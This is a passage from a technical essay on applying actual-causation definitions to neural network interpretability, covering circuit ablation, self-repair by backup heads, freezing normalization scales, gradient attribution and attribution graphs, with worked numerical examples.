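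Removing everything outside a circuit amounts to freezing it at zero, which can produce extra explanations. The network with a backup from the previous section shows how:

A = u, B = max(0, u − A), Y = 2A + 2B

Y is still 2u if we remove B, and also if we remove A, because B then produces the output instead. So A and B each form a perfect circuit for inputs of 0 and 1. But B is always 0 in the intact network, so it contributes nothing there. The full sufficiency check, AC2(b), rejects B's circuit because returning B to its actual value of 0 while A is still missing makes Y fall from 2 to 0.

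The circuit test in the XOR study doesn't include this step, so some of the 85 circuits may describe routes the intact network never used. Adding the step might shorten the list, but it wouldn't determine which logic gate a neuron computes, so many of the interpretations would probably remain.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could accept multiple explanations if each helps to predict or control the network. They could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Actual causation avoids part of the problem. Once we fix the variables, the input and the outcome, each version of the definition gives a single set of causes, although that set may be large.

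### Listing every actual cause

For a small enough model, a computer can list every cause under the modified definition. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that provably does this. The algorithm starts from the absence of the outcome and works backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that could produce that absence. To test a candidate cause with a particular set of frozen variables, it then only checks whether one of these combinations matches the context and the frozen values.

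The results for Suzy and Billy show how freezing changes the causes. With nothing frozen, there are four minimal causes, each a pair combining Suzy's throw or hit with Billy's throw or miss. When Billy's miss may be frozen, the only causes are Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit, each by itself.

Woydt and colleagues tested the algorithm on random models with yes-or-no variables, not on neural networks. It completed every test with up to 15 variables but ran out of memory at 16. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so more memory would not help much.

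Strobel and colleagues handle larger problems and explain the predictions of neural networks. But their variables are the yes-or-no input features, which the network only converts into a score. Their method never treats the network's neurons as candidate causes and never freezes them.

The search described in the previous section calculates a range for the network's score that covers many freezing choices at once. If the outcome holds across the whole range, the search discards those choices. If the outcome fails across the whole range, every one of those choices is a witness. If the range includes both results, the search picks one feature and calculates one new range for freezing it and another for letting it follow its equation. It tests the smallest candidate causes first and skips any set that contains a known cause, as AC3 requires.

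For the loan applicant from the previous section, the first range of scores when testing high income as a cause was 0.08 to 1.00. This range spans the 0.5 threshold, so it could not show whether high income was a cause. Splitting it by the two options for each of two other features gave four ranges, all above 0.5, so high income was not a cause. High expenses needed no splitting, because without them the score was 0.41, below the threshold.

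The new method's running time depended mainly on the number of features. In a network of 480 hidden neurons, the median time rose from 3.6 seconds for 6 features to 34.5 seconds for 28. Brute force took 92.0 seconds for 20 features, compared with 5.8 for the new method, and timed out on every run with 22 or more. The two methods found the same causes whenever both finished. With 10 features, the median time stayed around 4 seconds as the network grew from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons.

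Most of the causes were large groups of features. Only 52 of the 10,885 minimal causes in the completed runs were single features, so a search that changed one feature at a time would have missed more than 99% of them. The proportion could be very different in other models, because these were random and the ones with many causes weigh heavily in the total.

Strobel and colleagues also ran the search while treating the features as independent, so that changing one never affected another. This is equivalent to always freezing every other feature at its actual value. This search recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes. Of the causes it reported, 20.7% were correct and 74.3% were larger than necessary, because a change to one feature could not spread to others.

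They classify the remaining 5.0% as spurious, and 14.9% in a case study of a network that selects US food-assistance cases for review. These figures are puzzling because the modified definition permits freezing every other feature at its actual value. Any change that removes the outcome under the rule should therefore also satisfy AC2 in the full causal model, provided that the features have the same actual values in both.

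*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) avoids choosing a contingency by averaging over every possible state of the other elements in a small network, giving each state equal weight. By this measure, when both inputs to an OR gate are on, each makes a difference. If one input is on, the output is on in every state of the other input, but if it is off, the output is on in only half of them. We therefore don't have to decide whether to freeze the other input at 1 or 0.

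But the method requires knowing how the network responds to every state, which is practical only for small systems. It also concentrates on direct effects from one time step to the next. When applied over several steps, it ignores the actual values in between, such as Billy's miss, and many verdicts about preemption depend on those values.

### Networks with built-in redundancy

Chen and colleagues built their AND, OR and ADDER gates into a toy transformer with a single layer and two heads. In the AND and OR versions, each head contributes 1 to a sum s, or 0 if we ablate it. The output is max(0, s − 1) for the AND gate and 1 − max(0, 1 − s) for the OR gate. Taking an output of 1 as the outcome, we can compare the causes with what three kinds of discovery method found:

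| Gate | Output with two, one and no heads active | Causes under the modified definition | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | Each head | Both heads | One head or neither |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | Only the two together | One head or neither | Both heads |

When the OR gate was tested by noising, ACDC and a method that learns which connections to keep each found one head, while a method that estimates effects from gradients found neither. With both heads active, s is 2, where the OR function is flat, so both heads have zero gradient. Denoising starts from s = 0, where the slope is 1, so it detects both.

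If we want to know which head was a cause by itself under the modified definition, the correct answer is neither. Finding just one is harder to defend, since the heads are interchangeable and, under every version of the definition, either both are causes by themselves or neither is.

These two heads don't respond to each other, so to test freezing we need a backup that reacts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For example, suppose we add a component D to the network with A and B, and nothing reads D's output. With u = 1, ablating B alone or D alone leaves Y at 2. Ablating A alone also leaves Y at 2. But once A is ablated, ablating B as well lowers Y to 0, while ablating D still has no effect.

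*Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks components by how much their effect grows when a known set of important components is removed. On the indirect object identification task, this method recovered the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented in GPT-2 small.

Since B is the variable we have to freeze to show that A is a cause, the method could help researchers find witnesses in networks too large to search exhaustively. But it has to start from a set of important components, and a perfect backup can also hide which components are important.

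### From small networks to large ones

The disagreement about X-Proportion applies to networks of any size, because it concerns the range of a variable. Miller and colleagues point out that on the task with John and Mary, zero ablation would include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation would leave it out. In X-Proportion, the information that the head uses from the disputed connection never varies between prompts. A large model is unlikely to separate constant and varying information as cleanly. A connection in a trained model may carry both, so each kind of ablation would remove a different part of its effect.

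Exact search is harder to extend to attention heads because their outputs are continuous. Researchers could restrict each head to the outputs it produces on a few chosen prompts, but the results would then depend on those prompts, as they did for X-Proportion.

It is unclear whether large models have as many competing explanations as the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell as they trained it on more logic gates at once, at least up to four. The first trend would give a language model more explanations, because it is much larger, but the second would give it fewer, because it learns many more tasks. Their largest test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers but couldn't search the earlier ones, so the whole network has either no valid circuit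 or at least 3,209. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. As the prompts varied in controlled ways, the discovery algorithm returned circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable.

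*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for redundancy more directly. For each model, the study removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness score of at least 0.85, then searched the rest of the network again. It found no strong, compact backup circuit, but according to the paper, a backup could be spread over many more connections or appear only with different data. The two findings are compatible if the interchangeable circuits share essential parts, because removing one circuit would then disable the others.

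## Ablation experiments with later components and normalization free or frozen

No one can search every choice of which components to freeze in a language model, so researchers who study compensation usually compare two. They ablate a head and let all the later components respond, then work out what the same ablation does with the later components frozen at their clean values. If the ablation does more damage with them frozen, the later components must have been making up for part of it when they could respond.

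Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this gap into a definition. For one head and one token of text,

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit when the model recomputes everything after the ablated head. ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, with everything after it frozen. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair, Δlogit − ΔDE, is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

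In the rock-throwing story, the two measurements correspond to removing Suzy's throw while Billy's rock is free to hit, and removing it while his miss is frozen. A backup head's clean output is like Billy's miss, because it actually occurred but would have been different if the first head had failed. The modified definition therefore allows us to freeze it.

Rushing and Nanda asked whether a head with a large direct effect is important or irrelevant if the model compensates perfectly for its loss. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the head isn't a but-for cause, but it is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it when the compensating components are frozen.

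A gap between the two measurements doesn't prove that a backup exists, though. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The self-repair is 0.7x, although no other component has replaced the early one's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It has the same structure as the case where an antidote prompts the poisoning, in which most people don't count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. Rushing and Nanda identify anti-erasure by the later component's negative contribution in the clean run, a test that treats zero as that component's default output.

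In their experiments, a few neurons often provided much of the compensation. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens with the most compensation. A set of neurons that gives a witness on one prompt may therefore be the wrong set to freeze on another.

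The amount of compensation varied just as much. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair on average, but the repair for a single head could be close to zero on one token and exceed the direct effect on another. A head's average self-repair is therefore weak evidence about whether it caused a particular answer.

### The frozen scale in direct logit attribution

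Rushing and Nanda didn't need a second run to find a head's direct effect. They used direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into contributions from each component. Let r be the final residual stream, c one component's output, S the final normalization scale and u the direction in the stream that raises the token's logit. Leaving out constants, and treating the subtraction of the mean as part of u,

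logit = (r · u) / S

DLA(c) = (c · u) / S

Since r is the sum of all the components' outputs, the attributions add up to the logit. This works only because every component's contribution uses the same S, from the clean run. If we actually removed c, the scale would change to some new value S′. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the true direct effect by recomputing it:

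DE(c) = (r · u) / S − ((r − c) · u) / S′

For example, suppose the contributions to a logit add up to 10 before normalization, and the scale is 2. One head supplies 2 of the 10. If the head fails, a backup adds 1.

| Setting | Sum | Scale | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Head removed, backup and scale frozen | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Head removed, backup frozen, scale recomputed | 8 | 1.8 | 4.44 |
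| Head removed, scale frozen, backup recomputed | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Head removed, both recomputed | 9 | 1.9 | 4.74 |

Direct logit attribution gives the head a contribution of 1, but its true direct effect is 0.56, because ablating the head shrinks the normalization scale and so amplifies the remaining contributions. If the outcome is a logit of at least 4.2, the head is an actual cause, but ablating it shows this only when both the backup and the scale are frozen.

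The discrepancy is large in practice. Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 in which a constant replaces each changing scale. They replaced the scales one normalization step at a time, since replacing all of them at once ruined the model. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals, and the error in direct logit attribution fell to exactly 0%, as it had to, because the two formulas are identical when S can't change. The 49% is more informative, since it applies to the kind of model people normally study.

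An error in size may not matter much if the aim is only to find the largest contributors. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* compared direct attributions with path patching for neurons in one MLP, and the two methods gave nearly the same pattern but different magnitudes. This suggests that the rankings are reliable, at least for a few neurons on one task. But size matters for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a logit is at least 4.2, because an error in size can change the answer.

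Researchers can also measure a direct effect with the scale free. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) swaps a component's corrupted output for its clean one just before the final normalization. The later components have already run by then, so the swap can change the scale but not their outputs. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answering questions in an assigned persona, only MLPs near the end had a direct effect. The early MLPs also had large total effects, which must therefore have passed through later layers. Direct logit attribution measures a similar effect with the scale frozen.

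### How much compensation comes from normalization

Before Rushing and Nanda's work, researchers often treated normalization as a technicality. Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all self-repair, but found that the normalization scale accounted for a noticeable part.

Components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the residual stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except the final normalization, they derived

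Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

With the backup frozen, this is 0.56 − 1.11, or about −0.56, using the numbers from the table. The 0.56 comes from amplifying the existing logit and offsets half of the loss.

In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer, so no later head or MLP can compensate for an ablated head in the last layer, and any self-repair must come from the normalization scale. Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. A fall of about 2% adds 0.2 to a lead of 10 logits, which matters because a direct effect above 1 already counts as large. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's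 direct effect on that logit had been positive.

Their best-known figure is that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They warn against treating it as precise. It uses only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw percentages were too extreme to average. They also point out that the figure would be the same if normalization outweighed the direct effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the rest.

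Normalization's share also depends on how it is calculated. The paper adds up the changes in the later heads' and MLPs' direct effects, measured at the original scale, and assigns the rest of the self-repair to normalization. In the table, total self-repair is 0.74 and the backup accounts for 0.5, which leaves 0.24 for the scale. But if we start with everything frozen and release only the scale, it restores 0.44. Neither figure is wrong. They differ because the backup's response itself changes the scale, so normalization has no single share of the compensation.

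Rushing and Nanda suggested avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalization scale during ablations, or using path patching. Path patching removes this kind of compensation only if it also freezes the scale, but Wang and colleagues' version recomputes it.

### Freezing the backups of the name movers

The name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-studied case of compensation by other heads. The July 2026 study *Conditional Co-Ablation* zero-ablated the three main name movers and then repeated the ablation with their eight known backups frozen at their clean outputs. We can set these results beside what direct logit attribution implies if nothing at all responds:

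| Condition | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 2.57 |
| Name movers removed, everything later recomputed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, eight backups frozen | 1.72 |
| Name movers removed, everything later and the final scale frozen | About 0.05 |

The last figure is the clean logit difference minus the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52. Freezing the backups triples the drop caused by ablating the name movers, from 0.28 to 0.85, which is good evidence that the backups' response keeps the logit difference up. But the larger drop is still only about a third of the name movers' direct contribution.

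The study's measurements account for some of the rest. Removing the name movers raised the backups' total direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and raised that of the other 133 heads by slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. These 133 include heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the logit difference, so some of the group's change may be anti-erasure, with these two heads suppressing the answer less once the name movers stop promoting it.

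For the outcome that "Mary" scores above "John", freezing the eight backups wouldn't give a witness on a prompt that matched these averages, because the logit difference would still be positive, at 1.72. Freezing everything brings the difference close to zero, so the outcome would probably change on some prompts but not others. Where it does change, the three name movers are a cause or contain one.

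Unlike Billy's rock, the backups are already partly active in the clean run. Setting them to zero would remove the 0.57 they normally contribute as well as their response to the ablation. If the model then lost the answer, that would be weaker evidence about the name movers.

The study ranked likely backups by how much their importance grew when the name movers were removed. To check that normalization wasn't producing this ranking, it repeated the test with the scale of every normalization step frozen at its clean value. The ranking's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, rose from 0.941 to 0.983. With 8 backups and 133 other candidates, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 63 to about 18 out of 1,064.

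With the normalization scales frozen, the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average growth for other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative. So most of the backups' growth didn't depend on rescaling, which had mainly been adding noise from unrelated heads. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of a head's direct effect on the correct logit, whereas the 81% is based on how much ablating each backup changes the model's whole output, so the two figures don't conflict.

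The ranking also depended on which heads the study removed. The study also removed 16 other groups of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the size of their effect on the output. For these groups, the AUC for the same backups averaged about 0.40, which is worse than chance. So the components worth freezing depend on which cause we are testing.

However, the best heads to freeze aren't necessarily the ones that rank highest as backups. After removing the name movers, the study froze the top eight heads from several rankings and recorded the further fall in the logit difference:

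| Heads frozen | Further fall |
|---|---|
| Eight known backups | 0.57 |
| Top eight by growth in importance | 0.90 |
| Top eight by activity alongside the name movers | 1.97 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 |

The activity ranking uses only the intact model to find heads whose outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers. According to the study, a larger fall doesn't make a group a better match for the known backups, and the study's own ranking did better in other tests. But to show that the name movers are a cause, we need the frozen set that makes the answer most dependent on them. Of the four groups, the one chosen by activity comes closest, leaving an average logit difference of only about 0.3.

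### Gradient estimates with layers or scales frozen

Running a separate ablation for every component is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. The estimate for a component is

(corrupted value − clean value) · gradient at the clean value

where the gradient gives the effect of a very small change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied when this estimate misses important components. One reason is compensation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

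To fix this, they repeat the estimate with each later layer frozen in turn, then average the absolute values. They freeze a layer by setting the gradient through it to zero, which has the same effect on the estimate as holding the layer's output at its clean value. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, this corrected three serious misses among the neurons of Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so its indirect effects may have been cancelling each other.

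This is similar to searching for witnesses in which each frozen set is a single layer. Under the modified definition, one successful layer would be enough, whereas averaging over layers can dilute its effect. But Kramár and colleagues wanted better estimates of the total effect, so they used the frozen versions only to decide which components to test properly.

They also discuss freezing the normalization scale. Neel Nanda had recommended treating it as a constant when estimating the effect of patching something large, such as the whole residual stream, reasoning that the clean and patched streams probably have similar lengths but may point in different directions.

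Suppose, for example, that a stream has two numbers and is normalized by its length, and a patch changes it from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The length is still 1, so the normalized stream also becomes (0, 1). With the scale frozen, the gradient estimate is (0, 1), which is correct. With the scale free, the estimate is (1, 1), because slightly reducing the first number shortens the vector without changing its direction, so the gradient with respect to that number is zero.

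Now suppose the patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). Normalization cancels the change and gives (1, 0) again. The gradient with a free scale correctly predicts no change, but with a frozen scale it predicts that the normalized stream will halve. In this example, freezing the scale improves the prediction if a patch changes the stream's direction but not its length, and worsens it if the patch changes the length but not the direction. Patching in a stream from a similar prompt is closer to the first case, while removing a component that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream is closer to the second.

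Kramár and colleagues expected a frozen scale to help when patching the residual stream, but left the experiment to others. Baroni and colleagues later tested a related idea on their models without normalization, in which the scale doesn't change. On 480 prompts like the one about John and Mary, attribution patching of the residual stream was no more accurate in these models than in ordinary fine-tuned ones. They concluded that other nonlinear steps probably cause most of the error. This isn't quite a test of freezing the scale in an ordinary model, since these models had learned to work without normalization.

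Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, did freeze the scale in ordinary models. Their method, GIM, treats the scale as a constant when it calculates gradients and makes two other corrections. They tested each correction by removing it and checking how well GIM ranked the words of a prompt by importance. One measure of this, comprehensiveness, is higher if deleting the top-ranked words changes the prediction more. Without the frozen scale, comprehensiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answering yes-or-no questions.

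Freezing the scale didn't always help. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, comprehensiveness was the same or higher without the frozen scale on all six datasets. A second measure, which checks whether the top-ranked words are enough by themselves, got worse on five of the six. Freezing the scale still seems to be a good default for ranking. Both measures delete or keep many words together, so a method can score well by finding joint causes, and the scores don't show whether each word is a cause by itself.

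### Compensation inside an attention head

Edin and colleagues also found compensation within single heads. A head uses the softmax function to convert its raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so removing one score makes the other weights grow.

In their example, a head reads three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and contents 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we ablate only the first score, its weight moves to the second position, which has the same content, so the output stays at 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If we ablate both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

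Gradients miss this dependence as well. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j, and gⱼ the amount by which the output would change per unit of that weight. The gradient for the raw score at position j is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If every position with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, even though the head's output depends on those positions together. Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most important attention weights and found them in every input they examined. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets.

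Their correction recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even, and uses the result only to calculate gradients. Suppose the raw scores are 0, 0 and −4, which give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The third position, whose content differs, now has more influence, and the gradient for each of the first two scores at least triples. Edin and colleagues chose this correction because, in experiments, it came close to the effect of ablating several scores together.

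They use Pearl's story of a firing squad to explain the problem. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. Under the modified definition, the two shots are a joint cause, like the lightning and the match.

The attention head differs slightly because removing the first score raises the second position's weight. If the weights are separate variables, we can freeze the second at its actual value of 0.5, and removing the first score then lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. For an outcome such as an output of at least 0.8, the first score is therefore a cause by itself. The second position is a backup that already contributes half the output before the removal. But with the second weight frozen, the weights add up to 0.5 after the removal, while softmax weights always add up to 1. Someone who objects to impossible settings like this one, or like a train on neither track,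 can treat all the weights as one variable, and the two scores are then only a joint cause.

Edin and colleagues say that whether to estimate the joint or the individual effect depends on the causal question. The joint effect is appropriate if a change earlier in the network would alter several scores together. GIM assumes that such a change always would, and they accept that this assumption can be wrong.

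### Whether the scale is off the path

Hitchcock's rule is to freeze whatever lies on other routes from the cause to the outcome. To apply it to normalization, we have to decide whether the scale is on another route or is part of every route.

Suppose we write the final step as logit = N / S, where N is the sum of the contributions and S is the normalization scale. A head affects the logit by changing both N and S. To study the content that the head writes, we should test the route through N and freeze S, which belongs to a different route. We can't tell from S which name the head copied, and S also depends on every other component. Rushing and Nanda came to see the scale's part in self-repair as a side effect of the mathematics that didn't require any component to learn to act as a backup. On this view, direct logit attribution is right to give the head in the table a contribution of 1.

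The opposite view is that the model must divide every contribution by S before it reaches the logits. Actually removing the head will make the model recompute the scale, so the logit will be 4.44 even if no backup responds. Anyone who plans to remove the head needs that figure.

Some components also seem to work mainly by changing the scale. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but shift all the logits by about the same amount, so they don't favour any token. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average made predictions worse in the original model but had no effect in the version with constant scales, which was also overconfident. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons' effect too, so the comparison with the original model probably exaggerates the difference. However, the effect disappeared completely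 only when the scale could no longer change.

Suppose the contributions to "Mary" and "John" differ by 4, and a confidence neuron raises the scale from 1.6 to 2. The logit difference is then 4/2 = 2, and if these are the only two options, the probability of "Mary" is 88%. Without the neuron, the difference would be 4/1.6 = 2.5 and the probability 92%. The neuron is therefore a but-for cause of the probability being below 90%. If the scale is frozen at 2, removing the neuron doesn't change the probability.

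If the scale is a variable in the model, the modified definition lets a witness include it or leave it out, and either kind of witness is enough. The head in the table is a cause of a logit of at least 4.2 only because we can freeze the scale, while the confidence neuron is a cause only because we can leave the scale free. A researcher therefore has to run the ablation both ways to find both causes. If we instead treat normalization as part of the output's equation, there is no separate scale to freeze, and the head is no longer a cause of that outcome.

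A common outcome to test is whether "Mary" scores higher than "John". If the other components are frozen, also freezing the final scale will almost never change the verdict on whether a head caused that outcome. The scale divides both scores by the same positive number, so it can't change which is higher, apart from the effect of a small constant that GPT-2 adds after normalizing. Freezing the scale does matter for outcomes defined by the size of a logit, a logit difference or a probability.

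The normalization scales inside the network can change the order of the names, because they affect the inputs to attention heads and MLPs. The only way to find out whether freezing them matters is to run the ablation with them frozen and again with them free, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did for its ranking of backups.

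## Attribution graphs computed with attention patterns held fixed

Running an ablation twice, once with the normalization scales frozen and once with them free, is practical for a handful of heads. But an attribution graph shows how hundreds or thousands of small parts of a model influence each other and the answer on one prompt. The usual way of computing the graph freezes every normalization scale and every attention pattern at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and used it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a frontier model at the time. The core of their construction comes from an earlier paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda.

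### Building a graph for one prompt

Many neurons in a model's MLPs respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues use learned units called features instead. The construction has five steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation with few features active. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token.
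2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder. With attention running normally, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they record how far the transcoder's output is from each MLP's real output, and add the difference back as a constant error term.
4. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales at the values they had in the original run.
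5. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs, then remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 20% less of the behaviour explained.

After the fourth step, every activation and output matches the original model exactly on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

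For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

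*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through ordinary MLP neurons instead of using a transcoder. It finds that these neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from learned features.

### Why freezing makes the edges linear

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ) · eₜ

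where the sum runs over the layers ℓ to which s writes before t reads. Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the direction that t looks for in the residual stream. J(ℓ) is a matrix that carries a vector from the position and layer of s to those of t.

J(ℓ) sums all the paths between the two places. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and by the head's fixed copying matrix. Suppose s has an activation of 2 and one head carries its output to t's position with an attention weight of 0.9. Suppose also that, if the attention weight were 1, each unit of s's activation would raise t's input by 1.5. The edge is then 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.7.

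In the original model, the attention weight of 0.9 also depends on earlier features. A head's output is therefore the product of a weight and the copied content, both of which can change, so doubling a feature's activation needn't double its effect. Dividing by the normalization scale adds another nonlinearity. Once the weights and scales are held constant, only the copied content can vary, and each feature contributes its activation times a fixed number. Features have thresholds, but a threshold applies only after a feature has added up its inputs, so the total input to t is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

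### One witness for every edge

Ameisen and colleagues justify freezing as a way to make attribution well defined, and they don't mention actual causation. But every value they freeze comes from the original run, so the modified Halpern–Pearl definition permits freezing all of them as a contingency.

For a single edge, the frozen set W contains all attention patterns, scales and error terms, along with every other feature that could carry an effect from s to t. If we set s to 0 under this contingency, t's input falls by exactly A(s→t). Suppose t is active when its total input is above 2, and it has three incoming edges of 4, 2 and −1, which total 5. Removing the first source leaves 1, which turns t off, so the first source is an actual cause of t being active. Removing the second leaves 3, so this witness doesn't show that the second source is a cause.

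For routes with several steps, the features in between respond to the change, while the attention patterns, scales and error terms stay frozen. These three therefore form one large witness that the whole graph shares. Using the same witness for every edge makes the method fast and prevents researchers from choosing what to freeze after seeing the results. As with path patching, this one witness is enough for a positive result, but an edge missing under it might still appear under other witnesses that weren't tested.

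The untested witnesses matter most when a feature works by directing attention. Suppose a head copies content s with an attention weight p, and a cue k controls the weight:

p = 0.1 + 0.8k, Y = p × s

In the actual run, k and s are both 1. Let the outcome be that Y is at least 0.5.

| Setting | p | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Content removed, p frozen | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cue removed, p frozen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
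| Cue removed, p recomputed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The content and the cue are both but-for causes, but an attribution graph would show an edge of 0.9 from the content and no edge from the cue. Hitchcock's rule is to freeze variables that lie off the path under test. The attention weight lies on the cue's only path, so the rule would not freeze it.

These verdicts also hold only for the replacement model. To apply them to the original model, we have to assume that the transcoder's features correspond to steps the original performs, and that the error terms would stay the same if s changed.

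### Where the deciding step is missing

Ameisen and colleagues give two prompts for which the shared witness leaves out what we would most like to know. The first is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Language models often continue repeated phrases like this, a behaviour known as induction. The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". These edges correctly show that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt, but the graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained induction in much simpler models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

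The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. Its graph traces the answer to the letter itself and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Separate inspection of the model revealed three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer. The features work by attracting attention to option B, as the cue does in the toy example, so their main effect passes through the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

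They report many other prompts where this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". The usual quality scores don't detect it. The completeness score, for example, measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error terms. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reaches about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But the score doesn't count the missing causes of attention patterns as error, so a graph could score a perfect 1 on the "Aunt Sally" prompt and still leave out the first "Aunt".

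### Testing a graph by intervention

To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model and see whether other features and the output respond as the edges predict. Because one feature writes to many layers, simply adding the change at every layer during a run could count part of its effect twice. For example, the change at layer 2 could affect layer 3, which would also receive its own copy of the change.

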